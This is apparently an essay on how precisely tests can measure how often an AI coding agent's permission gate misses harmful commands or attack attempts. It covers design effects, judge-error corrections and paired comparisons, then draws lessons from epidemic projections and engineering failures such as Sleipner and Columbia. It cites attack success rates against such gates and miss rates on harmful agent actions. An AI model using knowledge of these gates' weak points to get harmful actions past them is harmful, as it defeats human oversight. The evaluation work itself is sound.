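With 20 scenarios, most of the error comes from how many hard ones happen to be included, so a hundredfold increase in runs hardly reduces it. Spreading the original 200 runs over 200 scenarios cuts the error by more than half. But writing a scenario usually costs more than rerunning one, so some repetition can still make sense on a fixed budget.

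The *design effect* expresses this loss as a single factor. If two runs of the same scenario have correlation ρ, then *m* runs per scenario multiply the variance of the measured rate by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

because each run shares part of its variation with *m* − 1 others. In the example ρ is 0.47, so ten runs per scenario give a design effect of 5.3, and 200 runs are worth only 38 independent ones. With ρ = 0 every run counts in full. With ρ = 1 all runs of a scenario give the same result, and only the number of scenarios counts.

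Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposed treating test questions as a sample from a larger, unseen population. NIST's later *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* fits a regression model to results from 22 language models to estimate variation between and within questions separately. The language models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. They answered each question more consistently on the table task than on the fallacy task, but their accuracy varied more from question to question. Repeating the table questions would therefore add less information than writing new ones. The regression gives narrower intervals than simple averaging but requires more assumptions about the data.

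When test questions are grouped, Miller adjusts the standard error to account for the grouping, but Bowyer and colleagues found that the resulting intervals were still too narrow in small samples. The adjusted formula also gives a standard error of zero if there are no failures. Bowyer and colleagues got intervals with the right coverage only from a Bayesian model that included the grouping.

Model discrepancy is harder to handle because it can't be detected from the test data. If a gate misses 5% of harmful commands in the simulator and 12% in real use, a simulated test with a million scenarios will give a very narrow interval around 5%. Morris and colleagues describe the same effect for biased statistical methods, whose intervals narrow around the wrong value as the sample grows. Testers need a better simulator to reduce the discrepancy and real cases to measure it.

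A test in which the agent never succeeds can support very different claims about deployment, depending on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that must pass four milestones to complete a dangerous task. Testers start it ten times at each milestone, and it fails all 40 times. From this record, the paper derives how many steps the agent could attempt in deployment before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. The limit is at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. Both figures also assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and point out that the test does not check it.

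### Three published counts for one gate

Anthropic has published three counts for Claude Code's auto mode. An outside company ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. In an earlier article, Anthropic reported miss rates of 17% on 52 real cases and 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic ones, which correspond to 9 and 57 misses. The exact 95% limits are:

| Count | Assumption about the runs or cases | Limits |
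|---|---|---|
| 0 of 720 | all runs independent (ρ = 0) | 0 to 0.4% |
| 0 of 720 | ρ = 0.5, equivalent to about 131 runs | 0 to 2.3% |
| 0 of 720 | each scenario always gives the same result (ρ = 1) | 0 to 4.1% |
| 9 of 52 | all cases independent | 8.2% to 30.3% |
| 57 of 1,000 | all cases independent | 4.3% to 7.3% |

The upper limit for the 720 attempts varies tenfold with ρ, far more than it varies with the choice of statistical method. We can't estimate ρ from the clean result, because estimating a correlation between failures requires some failures. Other systems did fail on the same scenarios. For example, 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review. Repeated runs of a scenario behaved almost independently if those successes came from 42 different scenarios, but were very highly correlated if they came from only five. Readers could therefore use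 the number of scenarios with at least one success to decide roughly which limit applies, although ρ might differ between products.

Whichever limit applies, it is for the rate at which attacks succeed against the agent and the gate combined. With the gate switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. At that rate, there is about a 50% chance that 720 independent attempts would all fail even without a gate. The clean result is therefore good evidence about how the combined system handles attacks of this kind, but almost no evidence about the gate's own miss rate.

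The 17% is a miss rate for the gate itself, measured on real cases, but 52 cases are too few for a precise estimate. In the earlier example, where this miss rate let 1.7 harmful actions through per 100,000 sessions, the interval runs from 0.8 to 3.0. The interval also depends on the 52 cases being a random sample of the harmful actions that agents propose in real use. If people collected the most conspicuous ones, the miss rate for ordinary harmful actions could lie outside the interval.

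The interval for the synthetic cases is much narrower only because there are more of them. It applies to cases the same procedure would generate, and it does not include model discrepancy. The cases may also resemble each other. If the procedure filled in 50 templates 20 times each and the correlation between cases from the same template (ρ) were 0.2, the design effect would be 4.8 and the interval would widen to about 3% to 10%.

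The intervals for the real and synthetic cases do not overlap, so the difference between 17% and 5.7% is unlikely to be due to chance. It may arise because the two sets contain different kinds of harm, because the synthetic cases are easier to recognise, or because the real ones are an unusual selection.

### Comparing two harnesses on the same scenarios

Running two gates on the same scenarios makes the comparison fair and more precise. Hard scenarios affect both results, so much of the error cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. Morris and colleagues advise comparing statistical methods on the same simulated data for the same reason.

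Suppose the old gate misses 48 of 800 commands and the new one misses 32. Treated as separate samples, the difference is 2 points with a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 4.1, so the new gate might be no better. But suppose that the two gates missed 28 of the same commands. Then the old gate alone missed 20, and the new gate alone missed 4. The paired standard error is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*

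where *b* and *c* are the numbers of commands that only one of the gates missed. With *b* = 20 and *c* = 4, it is 0.6 points, and the interval runs from 0.8 to 3.2. The data are the same, but now they clearly favour the new gate.

McNemar's test uses only the commands on which the gates disagree. If the gates were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 4 would be very unlikely. In Anthropic's study of human approval, testers and auto mode judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. That split is so uneven that any reasonable method would show the difference isn't due to chance.

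When results are closer, the choice of method matters, but the guidance conflicts. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for paired data, which did best among those they tried. Arawjo found that an older, simpler interval by Bonett and Price was more reliable in the worst cases, and that the Bayesian method became less accurate beyond about 125 items. Arawjo's ranking deserves somewhat more weight because Arawjo compared methods that others had developed, while Bowyer and colleagues were testing their own. Both advise against bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the test data many times, because they are usually too narrow in small samples.

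Pairing is simplest with planted commands because both gates judge the same text. With a live agent, the two runs diverge as soon as one gate blocks something the other allows. The tester can still compare miss rates scenario by scenario, but less of the error cancels out.

### Errors made by an automatic judge

The calculations so far assume correct scores. When a language model does the scoring, its errors can easily outnumber the real failures. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports that this happened at MagicSchool, an education company that runs 21 automatic evaluators on its product. Once real failures had become rare, even a 1% false-positive rate produced more false alarms than there were real failures.

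Suppose that a gate fails in 100 of 10,000 runs. The judge recognises 90% of the failures (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 97% of the other runs (its specificity). It flags 90 real failures and 297 harmless runs, so the measured failure rate is 3.87%, almost four times the true rate of 1%. With sensitivity *q*₁, specificity *q*₀ and true rate θ, the share of flagged runs is

*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ)

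Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1)/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

In the example, the corrected failure rate is (0.0387 + 0.97 − 1)/(0.97 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.0087/0.87 = 1%. Testers can also adjust the limit instead of the measured rate, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes. With this judge, a 5% limit on real failures becomes a 7.35% limit on flagged runs.

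*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates rates below a certain threshold and understates rates above it. For this judge the threshold is 23%, so it would make most gates look worse than they are. A judge that never raises a false alarm but misses a fifth of the failures instead makes every gate look better than it is. With such a judge, the upper limit on the failure rate after 720 independent clean runs rises from 0.42% to 0.52%.

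The correction's accuracy depends on the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which come from runs that people have also scored. If the 97% specificity came from 200 harmless runs, its standard error would be 1.2 points, and the corrected rate would have a standard error of about 1.4 points. The corrected rate of 1% would then be compatible with both zero and 3%. Reducing the corrected rate's standard error to 0.2 points would take more than 9,000 scored harmless runs. Lee and colleagues therefore include the calibration error in their interval and suggest collecting more human scores for whichever type of run contributes most to that error.

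Applying the same correction for judge error to two harnesses could also reverse their ranking if the judge recognises one harness's failures more easily than the other's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had the same judge score two models' answers to biology questions. Sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Using one correction for both models could reverse the result and favour the worse model with high apparent confidence.

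Fiedler found that a different correction, prediction-powered inference, was more stable. It takes the failure rate in the runs that people scored and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's flag rate on all runs and its rate on the scored runs. Arawjo also uses this correction. Lee and colleagues object that it becomes biased if the scored runs differ systematically from the test runs. A tester can largely avoid both problems by having people score a random sample of each harness's own test runs.

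An automatic judge's scores need correction even when the judge agrees closely with humans. NAAIMES tells evaluators to check automatic scores against human judgement on a representative sample, but Arawjo found that even a judge with close agreement can produce false differences between systems. For yes-or-no scores, higher agreement reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

When failures are rare, having people read every flagged run and a random sample of the rest can be more efficient. In the example, reading all 387 flagged runs would confirm 90 failures and remove every false alarm. The judge overlooked ten failures among the other 9,613 runs, so a random sample of 300 of those runs would probably contain none. By the rule of three, at most about 1% of the 9,613 runs, or 96, could then be failures. After reading 687 runs, the tester would know with 95% confidence that the gate failed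 in between 0.9% and 1.9% of the 10,000 runs.

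## Epidemic models used as forecasts

More runs narrow the interval around a simulated rate but don't reduce model discrepancy. The same problem is visible in epidemiology, where researchers publish numbers months ahead that can be checked against later case counts. Some of the best-known numbers were off by a factor of ten or more, partly because of flaws in the models and partly because readers used the numbers to answer a different question from the one the models addressed.

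Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, distinguish the two questions. A forecast estimates what will happen. A projection estimates what would happen if certain assumptions held, for example that no government acts, or that 70% of people get vaccinated. To turn projections into a forecast, someone has to say how likely each set of assumptions is:

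P(*Y*) = Σ P(*Y* | *A*) × P(*A*)

Here *Y* is the outcome, and the sum runs over every possible set of assumptions *A*. A projection gives P(*Y* | *A*) for only one set of assumptions, so anyone who reads it as a forecast is treating those assumptions as certain.

A projection can be correct even if the projected outcome never happens, because its assumptions may not hold. This makes projections useful for comparing policies but hard to refute, since a modeller can always reply that conditions changed. Testing that reply requires knowing whether conditions changed enough to explain the error.

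### Ebola in Liberia and Sierra Leone

In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014), which covered Liberia and Sierra Leone. It used a spreadsheet model that moved patients day by day through the stages of the disease. Each patient's risk of infecting others depended on whether they were in a treatment unit, in a safer community setting, or at home without isolation. Using data up to late August, the report projected about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015 "without additional interventions or changes in community behavior", or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases.

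According to CDC's *2014 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa* (2016), the two countries reported 24,802 cases in the entire epidemic. As a forecast of reported cases, 550,000 was at least 22 times the actual number. The factor would be larger if the count stopped at the projection's end date, because the final count runs to April 2016, more than a year later.

The press presented the projection as a forecast. International Business Times' *Ebola Virus Outbreak 2014* (2014) reported in its headline that 1.4 million cases were "predicted by January", although it also quoted CDC's director, who expected current efforts to prevent the worst case. Meltzer and colleagues had stated their condition in the abstract, and had added that the higher projections would become very unlikely once the promised aid arrived. They can fairly say that they labelled the number as conditional. Their later term for it,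 "worst case", is less accurate, because the model extended the current trend and an epidemic can also grow faster than that.

Extending a growth rate over almost five months is risky in any case. Meltzer and colleagues checked their model against about two weeks of later data, and it came within 9% of the reported cases in each country, but two weeks is too short to reveal much. If the 2,914 cases reported by the end of August had doubled every 20 days, there would have been about 400,000 by 20 January, compared with about 150,000 if they had doubled every 25 days. After two weeks, the two curves would differ by only 10%. In its list of limitations, the paper suggests that three months might be a more suitable horizon. It also treats the gap between the corrected and uncorrected figures as the potential range of uncertainty, which leaves out any error in the growth rate. The correction was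 uncertain too. According to CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015), by January 2015 the agency had consulted experts from the affected countries and lowered the factor from 2.5 to 2.0 for Sierra Leone and 1.5 for Liberia.

The modellers' main reply is that the projection helped bring about the action that made it false. *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response* (Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues) says that US officials recommended a rapid increase in aid partly because of the model. By March 2015, ten countries had supplied about $2.2 billion. The reply assumes that the projection caused the action and that the action slowed the epidemic. The first claim is hard to test, and some of the action did not depend on publication, since the September paper already mentions new commitments by the US government and international organisations.

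The second claim can be roughly tested. For Liberia, the original model projected about 23,000 reported cases by 31 October 2014 if nothing changed, but the country reported 6,525. In *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, Washington and Meltzer (2015) refitted the model to the actual counts, then recalculated the epidemic as if no patient had entered a treatment unit or a safer community setting after 23 September. This added 9,097 cases, about 55% of the gap between the projected and reported totals. The other 7,400 or so may reflect changes in behaviour outside these settings or before that date, which the original projection also excluded. The projection may also have used too high a growth rate from the start.

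Even the 9,097 is not an independent measurement, because Washington and Meltzer adjusted their estimates of the share of patients in each setting, and of the risk of transmission there, until the model's curve matched the reported cases. Fitting a model this way will tend to count any slowdown as an effect of the settings, whatever its cause. Action probably explains much of the error, as the reply claims, but these figures don't show that it explains all of it.

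Meltzer and colleagues also cite an assessment that the model's projections with intervention closely matched what happened. One of those projections had the epidemic almost over by 20 January 2015 if about 70% of patients were effectively isolated by late December. The World Health Organization first declared Liberia free of Ebola in May 2015 and Sierra Leone in November. Whether these later dates count against the model depends on how many patients were isolated, so the projection with intervention needs the same check on its conditions as the one without.

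A last defence is that decisions could not wait. CDC's modellers usually had a week or less to answer a question, and field data were scarce. This is a good defence of using the model to decide when to expand treatment units. In the model, starting a month later raised the peak from about 1,300 new cases a day to about 4,200. When cases are doubling every few weeks, acting early is better whether the doubling time is 20 days or 25. Urgency justifies a rough estimate, but it doesn't explain why the estimate had to extend to January.

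### The Imperial College model of COVID-19

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published results from CovidSim, a model that simulates individual people and their contacts at home, at school, at work and in the community. *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States "in the (unlikely) absence" of control measures or spontaneous changes in behaviour. The defence that the modellers labelled their worst case is stronger here than for Ebola, because they called the scenario unlikely in the sentence that introduced it.

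Britain introduced strict measures, so nobody can compare the projected 510,000 deaths with an actual outcome. NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020) summarises a later Imperial estimate that lockdown had saved 470,000 lives in the UK by 4 May 2020. But that figure is also a model's estimate of what would have happened without lockdown, so it cannot confirm that the first projection was right and that policy prevented those deaths. It would also be unfair to count the whole difference between 510,000 and the actual deaths as lives saved by government, because Ferguson and colleagues considered it highly likely that people would have changed their behaviour even without being told to.

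We can still check how much the figure of 510,000 deaths depends on the model's inputs. The model assumed that 0.9% of infected people would die, with a 95% credible interval from 0.4% to 1.4%. Deaths are roughly proportional to this rate, so the interval alone implies a range from about 230,000 to 790,000 deaths. Ferguson and colleagues varied the fatality rate and the number of people each case infects, and found that the relative effectiveness of the policies hardly changed, so the comparison between policies was more reliable than any of the totals.

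One of their main conclusions also left a wide margin for error. According to Imperial College London's *COVID-19*, a summary of the work, the best policy for slowing the epidemic without stopping it would have halved deaths, to about 250,000. Peak demand for intensive care would still have been eight times capacity. Even if the model had overstated demand fourfold, hospitals would have had twice as many critically ill patients as they could take. The reply that decisions could not wait is a good one here, because the likely error was smaller than the margin.

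Researchers in Amsterdam, London and Poznań later systematically tested how the model's results depend on its inputs. They used two scenarios other than the 510,000 one, in both of which schools close and people keep their distance whenever intensive-care admissions pass a threshold. CovidSim has 940 inputs, many of which play no part in simulating COVID-19. The researchers explored 60 of them, with advice from the Imperial team, and kept the 19 that affected the results most. They gave each of the 19 a plausible range and ran the model 3,000 times per scenario with different combinations of values.

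A sensitivity analysis measures how much of the variation in a model's output comes from each uncertain input. Rerunning the model with a new random seed is a much weaker test, because it changes who happens to infect whom but leaves every assumption in place. The seed is just the number from which the computer generates chance events.

Relative to their averages, deaths varied about three times as much as the inputs in the scenario with tighter controls, and twice as much in the one with looser controls. *Report 9* had given 8,700 deaths for the tighter scenario. The average over the 3,000 runs was almost double that, and a few combinations of inputs gave totals five to six times as high. Three inputs accounted for about half of the variance in the tighter scenario and two thirds in the looser one. They were the time between infection and becoming infectious, the delay before sick people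 isolate, and the effect of distancing on contacts. The last two depend on how people behave, which nobody could have measured before the policy began.

The same runs show that a single number can leave out information planners need. In the looser scenario, one run with the standard inputs reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days. With other plausible inputs, the model could reach that total in less than 200 days under the same policy.

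Even these wide ranges matched the UK's recorded deaths poorly. The simulated epidemics took off too slowly, probably because the real one had begun earlier than the model assumed. A sensitivity analysis cannot reveal an error in something it holds fixed, such as the scenario or the structure of the model. The Imperial team had not claimed that these runs would match deaths in the following months. The mismatch is evidence against using 8,700 as a forecast, but much weaker evidence against the advice to combine several measures.

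### Wrong assumptions and wrong models

A projection can fail because its assumptions were wrong or because the model produced wrong results from correct assumptions. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, a collaboration of modelling teams, scored these two sources of error separately. It published 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022. Each round after the first had four scenarios, made by combining two levels of each of two uncertain factors, such as vaccine uptake and the transmissibility of a new variant. For each scenario, four to nine teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths 3 to 12 months ahead.

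Howerton and colleagues first checked the scenarios' assumptions. For 14 of the 19 factors they could compare with data, the real value lay between the two assumed levels. The more serious problem was that in 7 of the 14 rounds, a variant the scenarios had not anticipated became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection. Omicron arrived so soon after the teams had finished another round that the Hub never released that round.

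Howerton and colleagues tested the models on only the weeks before any such variant took over and the scenarios closest to what had happened, which left 31% of the material. A well-calibrated model's 95% intervals should contain the real number of cases about 95% of the time. A typical single model's intervals contained it 40% of the time. The Hub's combined projection, which pooled the teams' results and kept much of the disagreement between them, reached 79%. Wrong assumptions cannot explain all of the failures, because most teams were far too confident even when their assumptions were roughly correct.

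In the rounds before the Delta wave, for example, the scenarios included a realistic range for Delta's transmissibility, but the projections missed the timing and size of the wave and scored worse than in any other period. Vaccine protection had faded faster than expected, and people had changed their behaviour during a quiet early summer. By contrast, the projections for the first Omicron wave were very good. The teams had data from South Africa, where the wave had started sooner, and behaviour in the US stayed fairly stable.

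Some projections also did well by luck. Howerton and colleagues expected the scenarios closest to reality to give the best scores, but this happened in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, projections based on less accurate assumptions, or projections for weeks after an unforeseen variant had taken over, scored as well or better. Errors can cancel out, so a projection that matches the outcome doesn't prove that the model was right.

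How good a score looks also depends on what it is compared with. For cases, the combined projection had 46% less error than a naive model that predicted no change from the current level, but 48% more error than forecasts made only four weeks ahead, which could use newer data. It identified just 24% of the periods in which cases, admissions or deaths were rising, which is when hospitals most need a warning.

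Many of the people who ran the evaluation had also produced the projections, and they chose the most realistic scenarios after seeing the data, which they acknowledge could favour the Hub. They had no data to check assumptions about closures and other restrictions. They also did not test whether the models correctly estimated a policy's effect, although estimating that effect is often the main reason for building scenarios.

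### Foot-and-mouth disease and the cull of 2001

That difference was at the centre of a dispute over Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic. Model results favoured killing the animals on an infected farm within 24 hours of diagnosis and those on neighbouring farms within 48 hours. The government adopted a national culling policy on 27 March. The most controversial part was killing healthy animals on neighbouring farms. According to *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK*, the disease infected 2,026 farms, and another 8,570 had their animals culled pre-emptively. Farming, the food industry and tourism lost about £6.5 billion.

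Critics objected that the government was acting on a computer model. *Wrong, but Useful*, a study of how modellers deal with uncertainty, quotes what Professor King, the government's chief scientific adviser, told a parliamentary inquiry: "Please do not say it is just a computer model." He argued that the incubation periods and other quantities in the models were estimated from this particular outbreak. This answers the charge that the inputs were arbitrary, but data on how a disease spreads before a cull are less useful for predicting the effect of the cull itself, which also depends on how quickly and completely people carry it out.

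The models' predictions for the epidemic as a whole looked impressive when plotted against later cases. But *Accuracy of models for the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic* checked one model farm by farm and found that it predicted which farms would report infection with an accuracy of only 5% to 15%. The paper defends the model on the grounds that two of its simulated epidemics agree with each other about as poorly. Chance decides which of many exposed farms catch the disease, so even a correct model could not have predicted which ones would.

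This reply is persuasive because it sets a standard that the model could have failed to meet, and for culls the model did fail. It predicted which farms would lose their animals with 20% to 30% accuracy, which was lower than the agreement between two simulated epidemics. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of predicting how people would respond. The model also simplified the landscape, which is a weakness because it was used to decide what should happen to neighbouring farms. *The performance of approximations of farm contiguity* explains that the model estimated the risk of spread from the straight-line distance between farms, whereas animals often infect each other across a shared fence.

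None of this settles whether the cull was necessary. In *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease*, Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues (2009) simulated the epidemic again and found that culling neighbouring farms nationwide reduced the number of farms that lost livestock. Their result supports the policy, but it comes from the kind of simulation whose use was in dispute. The actual course of the epidemic doesn't settle the question either, because its relative growth rate fell steadily and some slowdown after 27 March would have been likely anyway.

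Officials in 2001 could also say that they had no time to wait. *Parallels, differences and lessons* notes, in a comparison with COVID-19, that the effects of any measure take at least one incubation period to appear. Meanwhile, the public saw every rise in cases as a failure to act. Urgency is a weaker defence for culling than for the Ebola response, because extra treatment beds would have helped patients even if the projection was much too high. A farmer whose healthy herd has been killed cannot get it back if the model was wrong. Urgency can justify acting on a rough projection, but more harmful and irreversible actions need better evidence.

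### Conditions, inputs and scores

Modellers should state the conditions in the same sentence as the number, because a caveat elsewhere in the paper is easily lost when others repeat the number. Ferguson (2023), in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, told the UK's COVID-19 inquiry that he had no meetings or discussions with ministers during the pandemic, although his team's projections informed their decisions. For Ebola, a safer sentence would have been "about 550,000 cases by 20 January if isolation, burials and the growth rate stay as they were in August". Anyone offering a forecast must also say how likely those conditions are.

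Modelers should also vary the uncertain inputs, not just the random seed. They should give each input a range based on data or expert judgment, and vary the inputs together. They should report which inputs affect the output most, because those are the ones worth measuring better. If the model's structure is in doubt, a second model built by other people is more informative than further runs of the first.

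Finally, someone should score the projection afterwards, checking first whether the conditions held and then whether the model was right given those conditions. Projections that succeeded need both checks as much as those that failed. The score needs a simple baseline, such as "no change", and an estimate of how closely even a correct model could have matched events.

For a harness test, the conditions are the tested configuration and the mix of harmful actions. The uncertain inputs include how often the agent attempts something harmful, how vaguely users word their requests and what the agent does after a refusal. Rerunning the same scenarios does not vary any of these inputs. After release, the developer can compare the conditions and the miss rate with those in real use. OpenAI similarly scores the forecasts it makes by replaying past conversations through an unreleased model.

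## Engineering models used outside the range where they were checked

Engineers can often test a model in advance, while epidemiologists usually have to wait for an epidemic before they can check a projection of it. For example, engineers can break a concrete beam or fire ice at a heat-resistant tile and compare the damage with the model's prediction. But such tests cover only certain loads, sizes and speeds, and a model can fail badly outside those ranges.

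### Verification, validation and the validation domain

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) distinguishes verification from validation. Verification determines whether a model follows its specification and solves its equations correctly. It covers programming mistakes and numerical errors, such as those caused by dividing a structure into pieces that are too large. Validation determines how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use. A program can pass verification and still fail validation if it correctly solves the wrong equations.

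A model is validated for a particular use, so no model is valid in general. The Imperial College model of COVID-19, for example, was more reliable for comparing policies than for predicting total deaths.

The validation domain is the region of inputs enclosing all the points where the model's results agreed well enough with real data. Each output can have its own domain, so a model may predict one quantity well and another badly under the same conditions. A model can usually still produce results for inputs far outside its validation domain, and those results look no different from the others.

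For a harness test, checking the scoring code with dummy gates is part of verification. Validation requires comparing the simulated results with results from real sessions, and the validation domain would be the kinds of commands, users and tools for which the two agreed.

### Sleipner A

On 23 August 1991, a crew was lowering the concrete base of a Norwegian gas platform, Sleipner A, into a fjord near Stavanger to prepare it for its deck. A wall cracked, water came in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank within 18 minutes. Nobody was hurt, but the loss was about $700 million.

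The base was a cluster of 24 hollow cells. Where the cell walls met, they enclosed small triangular shafts called tricells. These were open at the top and filled with seawater, so their walls had to withstand high water pressure, and one of them failed.

The designers had calculated the forces by finite-element analysis, which divides a structure into small pieces, called elements, and solves the equations for all of them together. OGJ's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991), which summarises the investigation by the field's operator, Statoil, reports that the model had 23,000 elements. It underestimated shear, the force that pushes one part of a wall sideways past the next, giving only 53% of the correct values in the area that failed.

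NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016) shows how this can happen by analysing a simplified tricell. Standard finite elements stay joined as the structure deforms, but their stresses balance the applied load only approximately, and poorly if the elements are large. With coarse meshes, the shear calculated just to one side of the critical section had the wrong sign. With the finest mesh, the result still varied by about 20% depending on exactly where the engineer read it.

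A hand calculation gives the shear exactly. By symmetry, each end of the wall carries half the load, so the shear there is *pL*/2, where *p* is the pressure per metre of wall and *L* is the span. The designers apparently did not make this check. Their underestimate was a verification error, because the equations were adequate but the program did not solve them accurately at the ends of the wall.

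*Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) also describes a validation error. The designers calculated the wall's strength with formulas from Norway's 1977 concrete code, which overestimated how much compression helps a wall to resist shear. The formulas predicted that the wall would fail under 120 metres of water, but it failed at about 65 metres, although it should have held 70 metres safely.

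The firm that designed the platform had hired Collins and Vecchio, and a designer benefits when a national code shares the blame. But the official investigation also found more than one cause. SINTEF, the research institute that advised the investigation, named both the finite-element error and poorly anchored reinforcement. Statoil's team concluded that even correct forces would not have led to a correct design, because the joint needed its own detailed analysis. The builder later tested eight full-scale sections, and according to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018), the tests confirmed the causes the engineers had identified.

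The errors also defeated the designers' main safeguard, which was for engineers to check by hand the critical places that the software picked out. Because the software underestimated the load on the tricell walls and overestimated their strength, it did not pick out the ends of those walls. A harness developer who reads only the test runs that an automatic judge has flagged takes the same risk.

Formal quality assurance also missed the errors. Engineers designed the replacement by hand, using methods from 20 years earlier, because correcting the software would have taken too long. Ivar (1997), writing for SINTEF, called for commercial programs to warn users automatically about the risk of such errors.

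### Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During the launch, a block of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how engineers used a model called Crater to try to estimate the damage while the shuttle was in orbit.

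Crater was a single equation for how deeply a projectile would penetrate the tiles that protected the shuttle from heat. Engineers had derived it from a 1966 formula for tiny meteoroids, and normally used it on launch days to assess small pieces of ice:

depth = 0.0195 × (*L*/*d*)^0.45 × *d* × ρ^0.27 × (*V* − *V*₀)^(2/3) / (*S*^(1/4) × *T*^(1/6))

*L*, *d* and ρ are the projectile's length, diameter and density. *V* is its speed towards the tile, *V*₀ is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and *S* and *T* are the tile's strength and density. For projectiles of the same shape, the predicted depth is proportional to the diameter. The equation was meant for diameters of 0.4 to 2 inches, but the engineers entered 6 inches for the foam.

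The difference in volume was much greater. The largest projectile in Crater's tests measured 3 cubic inches, whereas the foam measured about 1,200, or 400 times as much. The foam's density, speed and proportions were within the accepted ranges, but a single input outside its range puts a model outside its validation domain.

Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the wing's aluminium frame to extreme heat. The engineers discounted this prediction partly because Crater had overestimated the depth of damage in tests with small projectiles, so they considered it conservative. That reason has very little force, because a bias found with small projectiles may shrink or reverse with one 400 times larger. Their other reason was that the equation left out the dense lower layer of each tile, which is much stronger than the rest. This has some force for a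 projectile of any size, although nobody had measured how well that layer would stop a large one.

Crater did not predict the disaster. Its prediction was about tiles, but the foam critically damaged the wing's leading edge, which was made of a different material, according to the board's findings as listed by Spaceflight Now. For the leading edge, the engineers used a similar formula that others had calibrated with ice in 1984. It predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees, and one of the possible paths they had calculated led to an impact there at 21 degrees. The engineers judged that the foam would not break through because it is less dense than ice. In July 2003, investigators fired a 0.76 kg piece of foam at a leading-edge panel and it punched a hole 40 cm across, as the journalist Graham Warwick reported.

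Columbia is an example of a validation error, because neither formula would have been reliable for a piece of foam that size even if the arithmetic had been perfect. When a result comes from outside the validation domain, it is sensible to look for other evidence, and some engineers tried. Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat shield, emailed a manager to ask whether the crew would be asked to inspect the wing, but never received an answer. The team never fully explained its assumptions to the mission's managers.

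Harness developers can make the engineers' mistake by arguing that the real miss rate must be lower because their synthetic attacks are harder than real ones. That may be true for the kinds of attack they tested, but they need real cases to know. In Anthropic's earlier figures, the gate missed a larger share of the real cases than of the synthetic ones.

### Matching the evidence to the decision

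NASA developed its standard partly in response to the Columbia findings. If engineers use a model outside its validation domain, they must now attach a warning to the results. They must state in the warning which limit they exceeded, by how much, and how this could affect the results.

The standard also includes a method for deciding how much care to take with a model. A team grades the model's influence on the decision from 1 (the team has ample data from the real system) to 5 (the model is the only source of information). It also grades the consequences of a wrong decision from I (negligible) to V (catastrophic). A matrix combines the two grades into a colour. Red means the model is a clear candidate for the whole standard, yellow means the project's managers and NASA's technical authority decide whether to apply it, and green means there is no pressing need to do so.

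In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a similar scheme for medical devices, ASME V&V 40. A developer first states the question the model will help answer and the model's exact role in answering it. The developer then assesses the *model risk*, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision, and sets a target for each type of evidence in proportion to that risk. NASA's standard requires teams to report how good their evidence is but sets no minimum.

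Take a developer who has to decide whether a coding agent may delete data on a customer's servers without asking anyone, and who has tested the permission gate only in simulation. In NASA's matrix, this decision and some alternatives come out as follows:

| Decision | Evidence | Influence | Consequence | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete customer data, no backup | One simulation | 5 | V (permanent loss) | Red |
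| Delete customer data after saving a backup the agent can't reach | One simulation | 5 | III (temporary loss until restored) | Red |
| The same, with a backup | Limited supervised use, plus ample data from a similar product | 3 | III | Yellow |
| Delete data in a disposable copy | One simulation | 5 | I | Green |

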